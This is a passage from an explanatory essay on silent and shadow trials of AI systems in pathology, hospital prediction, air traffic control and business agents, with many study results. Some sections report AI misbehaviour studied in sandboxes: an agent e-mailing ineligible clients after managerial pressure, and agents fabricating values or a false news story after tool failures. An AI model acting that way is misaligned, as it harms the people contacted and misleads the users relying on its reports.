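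To find out what happened to such cases, a trial must record each one from the start. STEP (Silent Trial Engine for Pathology) is software that keeps these records. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes the software's use in silent evaluations of EAGLE at MSK, Mount Sinai and the Technical University of Munich. Each institution writes its own connections to its laboratory records and computers, and the rest of the program stays the same.

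STEP searches the laboratory's information system at set intervals for eligible cases from a recent period and saves the results. These periods can overlap, so the same slide may come up several times. To avoid duplicate jobs, STEP builds a key for each job from the slide's identifier, its file location, and the model's name and version. If the key already exists, STEP skips the slide. Otherwise it assigns a run number, submits one job for that slide and records the job as queued. Retries of failed jobs get their own keys, so the duplicate check doesn't block them.

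The model's program must write one result file per run. If it crashes or writes an invalid file, the surrounding software can write a standard "failed" result so that a failed job doesn't look like a slow one. STEP collects the files at intervals, updates each job's status and adds an entry to an audit log. Staff can use the run number to attach information that arrives later, such as a sequencing result. Everything is in a database, so a restart doesn't erase the history.

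Together these records can separate five kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the records contain | What else staff need |
|---|---|---|
| Case never found | Nothing | A separate list of eligible patients |
| Slide unavailable | A case with no job, or a job that failed when it tried to open the file | The scanning log |
| Failed job | A job marked as failed, with any error message | The computer's own logs |
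| Late result | A completed job with its times | A deadline fixed in advance |
| Wrong prediction | A completed job, on time, that disagrees with sequencing | A replay, to find out why |

The first row is the most difficult because a search can't list the cases it missed. Suppose a pathologist types "adenoca." and the search looks for "adenocarcinoma". The search misses the patient, but no job fails and no error appears. Someone would find the omission only by comparing STEP's list with another one, such as the laboratory's register of EGFR test orders. Patients could also be missed this way if the service stopped for three days and then searched only the last 24 hours.

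A wrong prediction in the last row may still come from an infrastructure fault. Records like these would have marked every job on the kidney model's badly formatted images as completed. STEP's duplicate check has a related weakness, since its key includes the file's location but not its contents. If the laboratory rescanned a blurred slide and saved the new image under the same name in the same folder, STEP would skip it. If the laboratory moved the archive to another folder, STEP would treat every slide as new.

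Campanella and colleagues show that the software can run in three different hospital systems, but they do not report the share of eligible cases found, failure rates or turnaround times for any of them. They note that STEP's records make it possible to calculate these measures.

### Data that exist only afterwards

EAGLE was trained on the last slice from each block of tissue, which the laboratory cut after all the slices needed for sequencing. That slice has not yet been cut when a live prediction is due, so the team used the first slice, made for diagnosis, in both the rehearsal set and the silent trial. Accuracy on primary samples held up, but testing only on last slices would not have shown this.

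Hospital records have the same problem on a much larger scale. Staff correct and complete a patient's record for days after the event, and the research database keeps the finished version. A model trained on that database can learn to rely on entries that will still be blank, or different, when it makes a live prediction.

Stanford encountered this problem in early 2023 with DEPLOYR, its software for running researchers' models on live patient records. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) reports a silent trial of 12 models that each predicted whether a blood test would come back abnormal. The researchers had trained the models on records from Stanford's research database. In the trial, a model ran on data from the live record system whenever a clinician signed an order for the relevant test.

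All 12 models had a lower AUROC in live use, by one to eight percentage points. The sodium model fell from 0.79 to 0.71, and the calcium model only from 0.80 to 0.79. Corbin and colleagues offer three possible reasons: patients and practice had changed since the training period, some data in the research database were not available live, and the translation between the two systems was imperfect. They do not separate the effects of the three, but they found that the models were more accurate for patients with more data available. One remedy they suggest is to make no prediction when too much data is missing.

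An earlier silent trial at the University of Michigan did separate change over time from the effect of the data feed. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial of a model that predicts which inpatients will catch *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. From July 2020 to June 2021, the model produced daily risk scores, hidden from clinical staff, for 26,864 hospital stays. Afterwards the team extracted the same stays from the research database and ran the model again, so that only the data route differed between the two runs.

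AUROC was 0.778 on the previous year's patients from the research database, 0.783 on the new patients from the same database and 0.767 on the new patients from the live feed. The total loss therefore splits into two parts:

- change over time: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005
- change of data route: 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016
- total: 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011

On these figures, the whole loss came from the live feed and none from the passage of time. But the loss is small, and its 95% interval runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no loss at all. The team calculated its intervals as if the two versions of the new data came from different patients. Because both versions covered the same stays, a paired calculation would probably have given a clearer answer about the feed.

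The result also differs for the size of the predicted risks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, so lower is better. It worsened from 0.163 to 0.186 between the two years with the data route unchanged, then to 0.189 with the live feed. A hospital that used the predicted probabilities themselves, and not just the ranking of patients, would have had more trouble from the passage of time than from the live feed.

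I find the design more useful than the overall figure because it let the team trace particular faults. The pipeline didn't run on 10 of 356 days, and a problem with the hospital's admissions feed delayed some data between mid-December and February. In 46 stays, the two data routes gave risk scores more than 0.5 apart, and 41 of these included many days on which the pipeline had failed. An average over nearly 27,000 stays almost completely hides a fault like this.

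Other differences came from ordinary record-keeping. The label marking a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. Doctors cancelled or changed drug orders after placing them. The two data routes also processed the same ward codes differently. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the routes at least once, but only 20% differed in more than 1% of patient-days.

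Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the later version from the research database to see which differences mattered. For the first half of the trial, correcting medication history raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. Correcting current medications alone raised it to 0.774, and correcting ward locations alone raised it to 0.772. Most other groups made almost no difference. In response, the team replaced drug orders with records of drugs given, which arrive later but rarely change.

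A record system can also change during a trial. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, used DEPLOYR to run a model that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a harmful mutation. During the study, an update to the record system changed the names of some medications, and the laboratory added genes to the test. The model's AUROC was 0.77 in the live study and 0.76 on older data. But the team had planned for only 100 live cases, and the interval of 0.66 to 0.87 does not rule out a sizeable drop.

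During that study, the researchers also learned that a nurse or another colleague, rather than the haematologist, usually placed the order, which no historical data set had made obvious. They wanted the haematologists' own predictions at the moment of ordering, but a pop-up would have reached the wrong person, so they e-mailed the haematologists instead. When Kim and colleagues reviewed large disagreements between the model and the doctors, they found that some arose because the doctors had read outside records and free-text notes with earlier mutation results, which the model never received. An agent that disagrees with staff for this reason needs better access to records before anyone retrains it.

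### The case for making silent trials mandatory

Silent trials are becoming more common, but their methods vary widely. A February 2026 review in *Nature Health*, led by Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University, found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. According to Campanella and colleagues, the EAGLE trial was the only one of these to test a model that reads routinely stained pathology slides. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says the review criticised some trials for reporting measures of little clinical use and others for reporting the bare minimum, with no detail on how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist for running these trials.

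A separate review with narrower criteria, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), included only 18 studies of how medical AI performs or is overseen after development. It found little direct evidence from live use, most of it from rich countries and much of it from radiology. It lists problems including extra work for staff, poor fit with existing workflows and signs that users relied too heavily on the AI, which can't appear in a properly silent trial.

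Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the *Nature Health* review, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. She leads Project CANAIRI, an international group that is writing guidance for these trials. She draws partly on experience at SickKids, where the kidney model failed its first silent trial. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, she calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard" and argues that finding failures at this stage lets hospitals concentrate on models that work in their own setting.

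CANAIRI also wants the trials to cover more than accuracy. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list data security, the choice of thresholds, fit with the local workflow, fairness between patient groups and patient engagement. I think this breadth matters more than the mandate. EAGLE's trial would satisfy a rule that required only an AUROC on live patients, even without a count of the cases the pipeline lost. Requiring hospitals to count eligible patients and record what happened to each would add little work for those that already keep records like STEP's.

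Computing costs are a weak objection to mandating silent trials, since Stanford paid less than $300 for cloud services during its five-week trial of 12 models. Staff are the larger expense. Corbin and colleagues list engineers, data scientists, specialists in the record system, and network and security staff among the people needed, and many hospitals lack such a team. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites a study of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, of which only 61% check accuracy on their own patients. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas do so less often. A mandate without shared software or funding could leave these hospitals unable to adopt useful tools, or push them to treat the trial as a formality. Developers have little reason to pay for trials either. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) finds that prospective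 trials bring them costs and uncertainty with little immediate return.

Silent trials cause a moderate delay. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that among hospital groups that introduced models to predict when patients will deteriorate, silent evaluations lasted between two weeks and ten months, with an average of 4.4 months. Ethics approval adds some time. In the United States, these studies typically qualify for a faster review, but *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) advises that the ethics board must also decide whether the system counts as a medical device, which can bring further requirements. If a tool works, every month of delay makes patients wait longer to benefit from it, and it would be hard to justify the same minimum period for a common blood test and a rare cancer.

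The ethics boards for the EAGLE study waived consent, which seems reasonable when the predictions can't change anyone's treatment. Harvard Medical School's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that researchers should at least tell patients when an AI trial uses their data and may affect clinical decisions. That doesn't apply to a strictly silent trial, but it may apply to the kidney trial if exposure to the model changed how the clinic's nurse practitioner ordered scans. Notifying patients would take little effort and would cover such cases, whereas asking each patient for consent could skew the trial towards those who agree.

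## Air traffic control agents, from simulator to live data

An air traffic agent's hidden instructions are harder to score than a hidden prediction about a lung tumour. The prediction can be compared with later sequencing results, which it doesn't affect, but aircraft follow the controller's instructions instead of the agent's. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a simulated copy of the airspace where an agent's instructions can be carried out. Its agents have taken a trainee controllers' exam there and handled recorded traffic. The partners planned a shadow run on live traffic for 2026.

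### The controller's task and its simulated copy

The London Area Control Centre handles aircraft above about 19,500 feet. Its airspace has 32 sectors, which NATS combines into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on traffic. One controller normally manages each combined sector, often with a colleague who plans ahead. The controller tells pilots by radio when to climb, descend, turn or change speed. Any two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Each aircraft must also leave the sector at a height and place agreed with the next sector's controllers (a "coordination"). Existing software predicts flight paths and flags possible conflicts, but the controller decides what to do about them.

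A digital twin is a simulation that draws its data from the real system it copies. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes one that combines radar, flight plans, controllers' instructions and weather, with records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The user picks a sector for the agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. When one enters the agent's sector, the twin starts calculating its movement so that the aircraft can respond to the agent's instructions.

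That calculation is uncertain, because radar doesn't show how heavy an aircraft is or when its pilot will start a descent. The team took the industry's standard performance model, BADA, and added corrections learned from past flights. The corrected model can generate many plausible paths or a single most likely one. For Boeing 737-800s descending during one week in July 2019, the most likely path had an average error of 17 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in rate of descent. BADA's average errors were 23 knots and 1,009 feet per minute.

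This is a large improvement, but a sustained error of 566 feet per minute would use up the whole vertical separation in under two minutes. The comparison may also overstate the twin's accuracy. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), the training data came from July to September 2019, which includes the test week.

For the exam, the twin had to copy the simulator at NATS's training college instead of real traffic. The team fed it the instructions that trainees had given in earlier sessions and compared the aircraft's paths in the two simulators. Instructors advised that mismatches below 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. In the three exam exercises, the mean errors were between 0.17 and 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and between 10 and 37 feet vertically. Between 92% and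 100% of aircraft stayed within the limits, and the team checked the others by hand. So the agents almost certainly faced the problems the college had designed. The check does not measure how closely the twin matches real aircraft, since it compares one simulator with another.

### An exam for trainee controllers

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports how two agents did in the exam. Neither uses a language model. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules drawn largely from interviews with experts. Falcon represents each flight as a series of points and heights, and repeatedly adjusts them to search for the most efficient set that meets the safety and exit requirements.

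The exam belongs to a five-month basic course and takes place in a fictional sector called Medway. In this sandbox trial, each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises that the team had held back as a hidden test. A human instructor watched each run and wrote a report, and a separate human assessor then judged each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A pass requires a satisfactory grade in every area. The team left out two of the course's six areas. One was communication, because the agents send instructions through software and don't speak to pilots. The other was human factors, such as resilience after mistakes, which the team has yet to adapt for machines.

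| Agent and date | Areas judged satisfactory | Areas judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Both agents failed on safety even though neither let two aircraft get too close, which controllers call a loss of separation. Trainee controllers learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions followed. An agent therefore makes an error if it clears a plane to climb through another's height, intending to turn it away in two minutes, even if the turn comes in time. The assessor recorded six failures of roughly this kind for Hawk, plus one unsafe instruction. A program that only counted losses of separation would have given both agents full marks. Ninety minutes without a loss is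 also weak evidence of safety, since it is compatible with a true rate of up to two an hour.

Between the two rounds, Hawk's developers changed its rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and gave more priority to exit heights. The assessor noted three cases of aircraft missing their agreed exit height in January and none in August. Some of this gain may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so Hawk probably faced the same ones again after its developers had read detailed criticism of its first attempt. The college has 12 versions, and testing Hawk on the others would show how far the improvement carries over.

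Pepper and colleagues write that current agents are nearing human proficiency in routine scenarios. That seems overstated, because the agents have yet to pass the safety part of a basic course.

The team also checked whether examiners agree with one another. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some performed by trainees and others by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings, and they were about as consistent on agents as on trainees. That is enough agreement to separate strong runs from weak ones, but only one instructor graded each exam run, so some borderline grades could have gone the other way.

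### Processing power or method

*Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic trade body CANSO, includes an explanation for one of the failures. Richard Cannon, who leads Bluebird at NATS, said the team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up in real time with an instructor watching. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and failed. Cannon concluded that the problem was processing power, not the agent's method or logic, which would make it an infrastructure fault that looked like a model error.

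The mechanism is plausible given how Mallard works, another Bluebird agent that did not take part in these exams. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mallard tests each plan by simulating the sector up to an hour ahead. The twin runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so simulating a full hour would take 72 seconds, during which the radar picture would update 12 times. Fixing one conflict can cause another, so Mallard tries up to three fixes in a row, with five options for each, which makes as many as 125 combinations. Looking only ten minutes ahead would cut each test to 12 seconds, but Mallard would miss a conflict 15 minutes away. Kent and colleagues propose testing several options at once on separate processor cores.

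The published grades fit Cannon's explanation less well. Cannon doesn't name the agent, but the January results cover only Hawk and Falcon, and Falcon is more likely because its repeated adjustments take a lot of computing. Yet the one area Falcon passed was coordination, the part of the exam closest to teamwork. Carvell and colleagues attribute its weaker controlling to a tendency to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones, which is a matter of method rather than teamwork.

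Hawk's January grades match the complaints about planning and teamwork. But Hawk improved after its developers changed its logic, which is the opposite of what Cannon's diagnosis would suggest. Carvell and colleagues don't mention a computing limit for either agent. Cannon also cites "analytical results" to support the diagnosis but doesn't give them. The shorter horizon probably harmed the agent's planning, but the public evidence doesn't show that the agent would have passed with a longer one.

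A fairly simple replay could settle the question. The team would run the same version of the agent on the same exercises with its full planning horizon, pausing the simulator whenever the agent needed time to calculate. Examiners would watch recordings of these runs and the short-horizon runs at normal speed, mixed together and unlabelled. If only the full-horizon runs passed, lack of computing time would be enough to explain the failure. If both failed for the same reasons, faster processors wouldn't help.

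Falcon's search is partly random, so each version would need several runs. A final real-time run on faster hardware would show whether the necessary computing power is obtainable. If it isn't, infrastructure problems become harder to separate from flaws in the method, because an agent that can't decide in time is badly designed for the job.

Cannon said the team would speed up the code and test the agent again later that year. The only retest with published grades is Hawk's, but it came after changes to Hawk's rules, so it can't be used to answer the question.

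### From recorded traffic to live traffic

The team had also begun trials on recorded real traffic. Karp and Iannotta, writing in *Aerospace America* before Easter 2025, describe one in which an agent controlled recorded flights in the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers directed recorded flights in the sector above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising" but gave no scores. The controllers commented on the agent's work afterwards, and some of their most useful comments were about the twin. They said, for example, that a sector had the wrong shape and that aircraft would not have entered where they did. The agent could hardly have reported such errors, since the twin was its only source of information.

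The next step was a shadow run planned for 2026. An agent would receive the same current information as the controllers on duty and send its instructions to simulated aircraft in the twin, and researchers would compare its performance with the controllers'. Data would leave the operations room through a one-way connection. With no route back, nothing the agent did could reach a real aircraft, which makes this a stronger barrier than the software gateway in the refund example.

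As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published result from this trial and no public confirmation that it took place. In January, Keane and colleagues still described it as an aim. The project had recently gained access to a live data stream and was still developing the twin's ability to handle it. The "live trial" Cannon mentions in the CANSO interview was the exam, which used no live traffic. NATS (2026) does report a different real-world use of the twin's technology, assessing applicants for controller training in autumn 2025.

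The planned comparison could mislead because the controllers' aircraft are real and the agent's are simulated. If the twin's planes descend too smoothly, the agent will look better than it is. One remedy would be to run the controllers' actual instructions through the twin, which it can already do, and measure how far the simulated flights depart from the real ones. Differences between agent and controller smaller than that error would mean little.

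### What live data would add

Nobody has reported how these agents behave on live data, so what follows is reasoning, based partly on the requirements Keane and colleagues set out for the twin.

The most obvious problem that live data adds is late messages. Radar positions arrive about every six seconds, and Keane and colleagues want the exchange between twin and agent to fit within one such cycle, with a warning whenever the data become too old. Two airliners approaching head-on at 450 knots each get 5 nautical miles closer in 20 seconds, so a feed running 20 seconds late would hide the loss of the entire minimum horizontal separation. A lost or duplicated message could leave the agent with an aircraft missing or an outdated instruction.

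Live records also lack corrections that the team can make to historical ones. NATS's system sometimes logs "descend when ready" as "descend now". In historical data, the team can use the radar track to see when the aircraft began its descent, and relabel the instruction. A live agent expecting that aircraft from the next sector would have only the wrong label, and might plan for the aircraft to arrive lower than it will. Keane and colleagues propose checking live values against the historical record for the same period, much as the Michigan team did with its hospital data.

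For past flights, the twin can use wind estimates that include measurements taken at the time, but for live traffic it must rely on forecasts. The team can test part of this beforehand, since the twin can give an agent a forecast while moving the aircraft with a different wind that the agent can't see. Storms are harder to rehearse because pilots ask to fly around them. Live traffic will also include situations the twin doesn't yet cover. The team filters military, police and emergency flights out of its data, and the twin doesn't yet support holding patterns or instructions that take effect only when a condition is met.

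In the exam, the agreements with adjoining sectors were fixed in advance. A live feed would show real agreements changing, but the agent couldn't use a one-way connection to ask a neighbouring sector for a different height. The run could record that the agent would have requested a change, but not the neighbour's answer. The neighbour's real aircraft wouldn't make way for the agent's simulated ones either. A conflict just beyond the boundary might therefore count against the agent even though a phone call would have prevented it in service.

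Controllers also know things that the data doesn't include. Keane and colleagues consider it infeasible to check instructions against the radio recordings at full scale, so the agent would see the instruction but not the conversation that led to it. Suppose a pilot reports turbulence and the controller lets the aircraft descend. The log would show the descent without the reason for it, and an agent that kept the aircraft at its more efficient height would seem to have done better. Examiners would need to listen to the recording before deciding who was right, which is practical if they do it only when the agent and controller disagree.

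## Business agents whose data and tools failed without an error message

Business agents get no warning when a service ignores part of a request and still reports success. Engineers call this a silent failure. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as the complete set. An air traffic agent has the same problem when the record it reads says "descend now" but the controller said "descend when ready".

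Real services often fail this way. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases by sending them requests with small, plausible mistakes. Eleven mishandled at least one request without returning an error. Ten of those eleven ignored a filter whose name was slightly wrong and returned the count for the unfiltered search, which in the worst case was 691 times too large.

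Agents notice failures without an error message much less reliably than explicit errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 1,920 sandbox trials with six models, most of which had a fault added to one tool call. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no added fault, so some of the 58.8% is probably general caution. Telling the agents to check every result made no difference.

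Agents often give wrong answers even after a warning. In a sandbox built by Dip and colleagues, agents counted records in a catalogue with faulty filters and gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. The team then added a consistency check. In the refund example, the number of refunds above £20 plus the number at or below £20 must equal the total. If the service ignores the price filter, both searches return the full total, so the sum is twice what it should be. Agents that received a warning from this check still gave a wrong count in 70.1% of runs. When the surrounding software withheld any count that failed the check, the figure dropped to 1.7%, mostly because the agents then said they couldn't determine the answer.

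The check needs only read access, so engineers could use it throughout a shadow run. It would help them find faults that a comparison with staff would miss, such as a wrong count that happens to lead the agent to the same decision as the clerk.

### A simulated firm with faulty tools

Silent failures can also occur in a sandbox. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff. An agent running on deepseek-chat had to e-mail quarterly results to clients. It could search 415 invented contact records, look up portfolios, open documents and send e-mails, which were logged but not delivered. The firm could lawfully write to current clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing, which meant 14 people in the main data set. In scripted messages, a manager then complained that the agent had reached too few people.

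When the agent's instructions stated the three conditions, it contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs after six complaints. The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15, which is the result for three complaints. When the instructions stated only that the agent helped with client communications and reporting, it contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs and reached up to 220 people.

Voroshilov got these results only after throwing away 51 pilot runs because the sandbox's tools had returned wrong data without an error. An audit found four faults:

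| Fault in the sandbox | What the agent received | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Query in an unrecognised format | An empty list | The agent concludes that nobody is eligible and looks incapable |
| Misspelled field name | All 415 records | The agent e-mails everyone and looks reckless |
| One set of figures for every portfolio | Plausible but identical results | The agent looks up the wrong client and nobody notices |
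| Records kept in the order of their creation | The fifty most compliant contacts | The agent drops a legal condition and nothing bad happens |

The first two faults can cause agent failures. Suppose the agent asks for contacts whose "marketing_consents" field is set to yes, but the field is called "marketing_consent". The sandbox ignores the condition and returns every contact. The agent then writes to people who never consented. In the log, this looks like a serious model error, although the query was wrong by only one letter.

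The other two can hide them. The record-order fault was the worst, because an agent that widened its search still couldn't reach the people it should have left alone. With this fault in place, the study would have missed its main finding. Voroshilov invalidated 6 pilot runs after finding the first three faults and discarded another 45 after finding the fourth. For comparison, the paper's full results list covers 125 runs.

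Voroshilov found the record-order fault by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. No failing test had pointed to it. Looking for such protection is a good habit for sandbox builders, since people tend to investigate bad results more than reassuring ones. Now 15 checks must pass before any run starts.

The scoring software had faults too. One summary left out a category of breach and showed zeros for something that had happened in 17 of 20 runs. Another error counted e-mails as sent when a safety control had blocked them, which reversed the result of a comparison between controls. Anyone scoring a shadow run could similarly count its blocked write actions as completed.

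Voroshilov repaired the sandbox so that its tools return an error when something goes wrong. This makes the results easier to interpret but also makes the sandbox stricter than many real services, including the ten databases that ignored a misnamed filter. An agent could pass in the repaired sandbox and then e-mail a whole client list because the firm's real contact database ignores misspelled fields. A shadow run on the real database would record both the faulty query and the oversized reply. This particular failure would be hard to miss because the agent's recipient list would be far longer than the one staff had drawn up.

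The study has clear limits as evidence about agents. The firm, its records and the manager's messages are invented. One person designed the test and judged the breaches, and that person has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. As Voroshilov says, the 13 of 15 result is not an estimate of how often real firms' agents would break the law. These limits affect the list of sandbox faults much less, because anyone can reproduce a search that ignores a misspelled field.

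Established benchmarks have similar faults. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, audited 34 simulated tools in four of them and confirmed seven defects. One was in tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. According to the tool's documentation, a phone line must be active before a customer can buy more data for it. The code for that check is switched off, so the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line, billed the customer $80 and reported success. The researchers then built 1,120 test paths that suspended a line, bought data and reactivated the line. The benchmark gave every path full marks with the faulty tool and failed every path after they repaired it. None of the benchmark's reference solutions buys data for a suspended line, so the defect may rarely affect published scores.

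MedAgentBench, a test for hospital agents, tells the agent that each change to a patient's record has succeeded, but never changes the record. The MedAgentBench paper documents this simplification, but the agent isn't told. The gateway in a shadow run also returns false confirmations, which is acceptable if the scores describe only what the agent requested. It would be wrong to report that the agent "completed" 400 refunds when it only requested them.

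### A weight that the live service did not use

Some mismatches between systems exist only in the live service, and no sandbox would reproduce them. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a platform that worked inside three of Tencent's recommendation businesses for 78 days. Staff type requests into the company's chat system, and a language model picks a prepared procedure to carry out. Staff read the answers and acted on some of them, so this was live use, not a shadow run.

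One of the businesses chooses what customers see after they make a telecoms payment. The page has up to four slots, filled from 46 possible items. A model predicts how likely a customer is to click on each item, and a weight set by the business team moves the item up or down the ranking. The team makes about 920 weight changes in 30 days. Before each one, it can ask the agent how the change would affect revenue.

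The configuration table contains the weights the team chose. But a separate system that enforces quotas and rate limits also affects the ranking, so the weight in use can differ from the one in the table. The agent estimated the weight in use by dividing each item's final score by its predicted click rate. In an example with invented numbers, an item with a predicted click rate of 4% and a configured weight of 0.67 should score 0.0268. If its score in the daily data is 0.0004, the weight in use is 0.0004 / 0.04, or 0.01, which is 67 times lower than the team intended. The agent found a gap of that size for one real item.

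The finding led to an engineering ticket against the rate-limit system. Ao and colleagues do not say how the engineers responsible for that system replied, and they report no other independent confirmation. They are therefore the only people who vouch for the finding, and they work at Tencent and are describing their own platform.

The agent's conclusion could be wrong in two ways. The calculation gives the true weight only if nothing else, such as the item's price, affects the score. The system may also have been working as designed, since a quota is supposed to hold items back. The fault would then be that the configuration table didn't show the business team that this was happening. Comparing the agent's estimate with the rate-limit system's log for the same item and day would probably settle both questions.

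The mismatch matters because the agent predicts the effect of a change by recalculating the ranking. The agent also identified seven items that customers almost never saw. Based on the paper's brief description, these items appear to have come first in 38.3% of about 12 million calculated rankings. A sandbox with a perfect copy of the configuration table would have repeated this error. A shadow run could reveal it if somebody compared the calculated rankings with the pages customers received.

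The evidence is better for a fault in another of the three businesses. A reference table there had several rows for each combination of region and phone company, instead of the one the software required. Joining it to the customer data produced two or three copies of many records, which went into the training data without an error message. The team traced the fault in eleven steps, from comparing total volumes down to counting the rows for single events, and later turned these steps into a procedure that the agent can run. After the repair, the system counted 6,943 conversions, about 0.3% fewer than the 6,961 the business team had separately reported. An outside count like this is a much stronger check than the software's report that a job has finished.

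The third business found its faults before they did damage. The agent's procedure checks nine source tables before it trains a model. On first use, the check found that one table was in a different database from the one in the instructions, another was updated weekly instead of daily, and a payments table had no data for January. Ao and colleagues say that training would have run anyway and produced a corrupted model. This is plausible for the two tables with missing dates, since a join fills the gaps with blanks, but a wrong database name would normally cause an error.

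### How an error message became a news story

A language model can also turn an error into convincing text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that has run on one Mac since March 2026. It belongs to one person, not a company, but it is in daily use. About 40 scheduled jobs collect papers, news and notes, which language models summarise. The assistant then sends the results to its owner by WhatsApp and Discord.

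One night, the assistant sent an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was no crisis. The analysis came about in five steps:

1. Text from a web page contained a malformed character, which made a program crash halfway through writing a request to a language model.
2. The incomplete request produced an "HTTP 400" error, the standard code for an invalid request.
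3. A logging function wrote the error to the same output channel as the results, so the next program saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a summary of the notes.
4. A second request gave the model a collection of these error messages and asked it to find connections between topics.
5. The model wrote a confident article about trouble at a technology platform, and the assistant delivered it as a normal digest.

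Wu's main fix was to send log messages to a separate error channel, which meant changing one line of code. Wu also cleaned up malformed characters and added instructions not to make up information. The fault began in the infrastructure, although a more careful model might have recognised the error messages as errors.

Sandbox tests suggest that agents fairly often make things up after a tool call fails. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents gave a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply indicated a failure. Adding a sentence to the agents' instructions that named a failure state reduced the rate about tenfold. This looks more promising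 than the general instruction to check results, which had no effect in Kraishan's trials, but the two sets of tests used different tasks and faults.

The Hugging Face story was one of 22 silent failures that Wu documented between 9 April and 2 June 2026:

| Type | Incidents | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Quirk of the computer or operating system | 1 | Code that works in development fails on the Mac |
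| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Error lost or stripped of its cause | 5 | A message about an exhausted quota reached the owner as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Error turned into false content | 4 | The Hugging Face story |
| Missed operational step or blocked diagnosis | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

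Wu reports that the failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. That name was reserved for a control file, and the file's contents made the model answer every message with a short code. The software removed that code before delivery, so the owner received nothing.

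In the 60-day case, backups to an external disk failed because macOS had denied permission to scheduled programs. It had also denied permission to the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the owner's software recorded as normal.

A person reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of the failures, though the owner may read the output more closely than most users would. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none, partly because Wu counted only failures that had got past the automated checks. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and judged that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but that checks added afterwards would stop 13 from happening again.

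Wu and the AI model Claude, who operated the system, classified its failures themselves. Claude had also helped build the assistant and write the incident reports, and it drafted the paper. Nobody independent repeated the classification, and Wu accepts that reasonable people might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents count as silent. The 70% figure is also approximate. The accounts of individual incidents, with their timelines and chains of causes, are more useful evidence than the totals.

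A shadow run of this assistant would not have caught the Hugging Face story automatically, because no member of staff writes a nightly digest of the same notes to compare with the assistant's. Somebody would have had to read the hidden digest, wonder about the crisis, and then find the error messages in the recorded inputs.

### The output checker's 26 days without an alarm

Wu then tried to automate some of this reading. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a checker that reads the assistant's output once a day. Its five fixed rules look for error codes in the text, strong claims from weak sources, phrases from earlier fabrications, forced analogies without evidence, and repeated filler. If a rule finds a match, a language model reads the text and must support any problem it reports with an exact quote.

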